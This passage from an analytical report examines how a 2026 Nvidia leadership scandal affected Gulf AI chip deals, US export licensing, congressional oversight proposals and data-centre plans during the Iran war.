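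The difficulty is the president's veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A president is less likely to veto a whole defence bill over a few pages on chips. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over other issues, but Congress overrode him.

Of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act would do most to change the balance Winter-Levy described. The House version would let Congress block an individual licence by passing a joint resolution during the 30-day notice period. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would seldom succeed. Congress has had the same power over arms sales since the 1970s, and members have introduced about 300 resolutions without ever stopping a sale. The Senate bill as introduced requires the notice but has no special procedure for blocking a licence. Banks's summary of the defence-bill version does not mention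 one either.

Before the State Department formally notifies Congress of an arms sale, it consults the relevant committees, and it generally waits if a chair or senior minority member objects. A similar practice for chips would give a few members real influence over sales to China. But even the House version would give Congress no new say over licences for chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because they are not countries of concern.

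Members who object to Gulf chip sales can already call Lutnick to testify, as the Banking Committee has done, or delay an arms sale to the Gulf government involved. Democrats will have more opportunity to call him from January, when they take control of Congress.

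## What analysts predicted for the Gulf and what followed

The first warning that Nvidia's troubles could spread to the Gulf came on 10 November, while Huang was still chief executive, in Al-Monitor's newsletter *Does Middle East have Nvidia problem?* (2026). Two days later, Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026) said the consequences could be significant because governments in the region had built their technology plans around Nvidia's chips and investments. Analysts made more specific predictions in Fortune on 18 November and in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, on 19 November.

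All of these forecasts came before Huang's return on 23 November, which the forecasters did not expect. According to a photo caption in *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game* (Cabral, 2026), analysts thought he was unlikely to come back. That was a reasonable view two days after Nvidia's chair had ruled it out, but most of the forecasts therefore describe an Nvidia without Huang, a situation that lasted eleven days.

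| What would change | Who predicted it | Forecast for the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Personal diplomacy | Mohammed Soliman, Middle East Institute | Existing deals survive but lose momentum |
| Personal diplomacy | Linda Sui, Smart Analytics Global | Partnerships stay largely intact; Nvidia may expand its influence abroad more slowly |
| Personal diplomacy | Irina Tsukerman, geopolitical analyst | Negotiations over data centres may slow down |
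| Nvidia's caution | Sam Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment | Nvidia honours its contracts, checks end uses more and announces fewer new deals |
| US licensing | Melissa Hancock, Fortune | Washington may become more reluctant to approve chips |
| US licensing | Irina Tsukerman | Talks with Washington about access to chips may become harder |

The analysts disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Soliman, Sui and Winter-Levy all expected the existing agreements to survive, so they saw the main risk as being to future deals. Such forecasts are hard to check because news outlets seldom report deals that never happen.

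### Huang's relationships

Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf's relationship with Nvidia was "pretty solid and institutional" because the G42 and Humain deals rested on agreements between governments. He still thought losing Huang as the main driver "takes something off the table". Winter-Levy said Huang's relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly.

Tsukerman was gloomier and warned of slower negotiations, but little evidence supported her. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026), which summarised The National's interviews, noted that the newspaper had not identified any project whose schedule or commitments had changed.

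Huang's return removed the main reason for these forecasts. His relationship with Trump, which was his most valuable, had also survived his absence. Eyal (2026) argued in *Who are the winners and losers from the Jensen Huang affair* on 14 November that Huang's exit had cost Nvidia its key political links. But Trump had publicly stood by Huang earlier that week and later campaigned for his return.

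Huang may not be able to help Gulf buyers as much as before. The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Job May Be Even More Difficult Now* noted that before he left, he faced growing competition and questions about Nvidia's huge funding commitments to customers. Investigators are now also examining his foreign contacts. These pressures may make him more careful about meeting privately with foreign rulers and lobbying the White House on their behalf, even if the president is still willing to talk to him.

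### A more cautious Nvidia

Winter-Levy's prediction that Nvidia would pay more attention to compliance has proved the most accurate. On 17 November, while Huang was still out, the company announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Nvidia's trade compliance and national security teams would report to the committee, and Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, would oversee their daily work. Nvidia kept the committee after Huang returned and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

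Winter-Levy had expected the change of leadership to make Nvidia more careful. But the new controls stayed in place after Huang returned, so the investigations into chip smuggling are a better explanation for them. Nvidia is therefore likely to ask Gulf customers more questions about their tenants, even under Huang. It is not publicly known whether it has started.

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* (2026) reported that Kress also signalled caution about "backstopping", which means promising to cover a customer's obligations if the customer can't. Fewer guarantees could leave Gulf data centres with fewer tenants. But Kress was in charge for only eleven days, and Huang had built up the guarantees, so her caution may not have lasted.

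The evidence so far supports Winter-Levy on existing contracts. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's chair, said he expected the company to meet its commitments to customers without interruption. A chair would be likely to say this in any crisis, but the company's results also did not suggest a business in trouble. Revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter.

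#### The Israeli plan

Winter-Levy also expected "fewer splashy announcements of new deals" with the Gulf. Nvidia made a high-profile announcement on 30 November, a week after Huang's return, but it was for Israel. According to Nvidia (2026), four partner companies will install more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips in Israeli data centres, in phases through 2030. That is over seven times the number in Humain's October plan.

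ABC News' *Nvidia and others unveil plans for AI factory build-out in Israel* (2026) described Nvidia as "committing" the chips. According to Nvidia's announcement, the partners will deploy the chips, and work is already under way. The project therefore looks more like sales than a gift or an investment by Nvidia, and the partners had probably agreed on much of it before the scandal.

The announcement shows that Nvidia was still willing to publicise a large project in the Middle East, but it is much weaker evidence about the Gulf, because Israel is an easier place for Nvidia to do business. The US government exempted Israel from the 2023 licence requirement that still applies to Saudi Arabia. Israel already hosts some of Nvidia's largest operations outside the United States, and the company has chosen a site there for a new campus for 10,000 workers. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also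 backed Huang publicly and called his reinstatement "good news", while Gulf governments stayed quiet.

The plan to install 200,000 chips in Israel is too small to reduce the supply for Gulf buyers much. Megaspeed's subsidiary recorded a price of about $45,000 per GB300, including the rack. At that price, the chips would cost about $9 billion, roughly a week of sales for Nvidia's data-centre business, and the partners will install them over several years. The newer Rubin chips may cost more, but even at double the price, the plan would equal about two weeks of sales.

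### US licensing

Hancock reported that Gulf governments' more immediate concern was whether Washington would slow chip approvals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under attack over Megaspeed and might have preferred to delay a decision on a large Saudi application.

Other commentators correctly expected Washington to get tougher on China. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) appeared on 16 November, the same day the US government released its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. However, officials had started work on the rule before the scandal, so its release is only modest evidence that Huang's departure hardened policy.

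The rule did not change Saudi Arabia's licence requirement or G42's exemption. It restricted Chinese tenants, but this is different from the slower approvals that Hancock and Tsukerman predicted.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States also signed a new AI agreement with two Gulf states while Huang was away. On 15 November the UAE and Qatar joined the United States, Israel, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom in the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US initiative launched in December 2025 to protect the supply of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI.

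Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported that the signatories had set out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure they needed to protect. They also proposed five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, security hubs and resilience. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, wrote that the declaration was meant to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the partners agreed to treat this as a shared task amid competition with China.

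This is weak evidence that the scandal had not made Washington wary of the UAE. Ten governments could not have negotiated the declaration in the three days after the resignation, so the talks must have begun earlier, and the reported terms include no commitment to supply chips.

Signing the declaration also gave no protection from export controls. Singapore signed on the Sunday, and the next day Washington released a rule that put Singapore under a new licence requirement for AI chips. That gives Emirati officials reason to doubt that the declaration will help G42 keep its exemption in April.

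Saudi Arabia did not sign. The UAE had also received its July exemption alone, so this difference between the two countries predates the scandal.

### What the lack of news can show

By 6 December, neither Nvidia nor any Gulf buyer appeared to have announced that an order was cancelled or late because of the scandal, and the US government had not announced a decision to grant or withhold a Gulf licence. A sudden collapse would have been hard to hide, so the lack of announcements suggests there wasn't one. It is weak evidence about delays, because only 24 days had passed since the resignation and most of the relevant decisions are private.

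Licences are the hardest to observe. US law generally keeps applications confidential, so outsiders would learn of a stalled Saudi application only if someone leaked it or complained. Approval is also normally slow. Federal agencies have up to 90 days to decide an application or refer a dispute over it to the president, and Humain waited six months between its first agreement with Nvidia and its authorisation in November 2025. An official could have decided on 12 November to hold up every Saudi application without outsiders noticing anything unusual by 6 December.

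G42 provides even less evidence about the predicted slowdown in approvals. The company needed no licence for its chips, so it could not have faced slower approvals before April.

New deals are also infrequent. Nvidia and its partners announced four large Gulf projects in the 18 months before the scandal: Humain's first data centres, Stargate UAE, Humain's plan for 600,000 chips and its smaller plan of October 2026. If such announcements came at random at that rate, about five out of six 24-day periods would have none. Testing Winter-Levy's prediction of fewer announcements will take at least a year.

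A small delay would not show up in Nvidia's accounts either. By 19 November, EconoTimes had found no report from Nvidia of changed deals. But all 27,000 chips in Humain's October plan would cost about $1.2 billion at the price Megaspeed's subsidiary recorded. Nvidia had forecast quarterly revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, or $3.9 billion, so it could lose the whole Saudi programme and still meet its forecast. The full quarterly filing might have included more detail on risks to particular markets, but Nvidia told regulators in early December that the filing would be late.

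The first useful test in Saudi Arabia was only weeks away: before the end of 2026, Humain was due to start installing the B300 systems in its October plan. If it missed that date, outsiders could not blame Nvidia until they knew whether the chips, the licence or the building was late.

### The war with Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 disrupted Gulf data centres before reports about Huang's private life appeared. Amazon said in early March that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. These were ordinary cloud facilities, not the new AI campuses, but the attacks showed that Iran could damage the kind of building the Gulf's plans depend on.

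A large data centre is hard to defend. It can't move, satellites can easily find it, and much of its cooling and electrical equipment stands outdoors. An attacker may be able to stop the chips working by damaging only a transformer or a cooling plant, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

The most important effect has been on the Abu Dhabi campus, where a reported plan to spread out the later sites makes the location and design of four-fifths of the capacity uncertain. No comparable effect of the scandal has been reported.

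G42 and Humain both played down the war's effect. They may be right about the buildings already under construction, but both companies need tenants and investors who believe the sites are safe.

Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region had not changed, Combs reported. Nvidia doesn't have to build the facilities or pay for missile defences, but its assurance still makes the more pessimistic forecasts about the scandal less plausible. If its plans survived more than seven months of war, they were unlikely to end because of eleven days under a different chief executive.

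#### Which delays came first

The scandal also can't explain why the halls in Abu Dhabi weren't ready on time, because Khazna had missed its deadline for the first 200 MW more than a month before the New York Times report about Huang.

The war is a better explanation, although probably not the only one. Adding protection against air attack to a half-built site takes time, and war can make contractors and insurance more expensive. But Khazna also builds slowly for ordinary reasons, since its data centre in Ajman had missed its original date before the war began.

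In Saudi Arabia, Humain was already short of money and licences before November, and that shortage looks like a more immediate limit than the war or the scandal. The scandal could make licences harder to get if Lutnick's department becomes more cautious, and lenders could charge more because of the risk from the war.

The war made Abu Dhabi a more dangerous place to put 100,000 chips, but it also helped the UAE import them. Washington cited Emirati help against Iran when it eased licensing in July.
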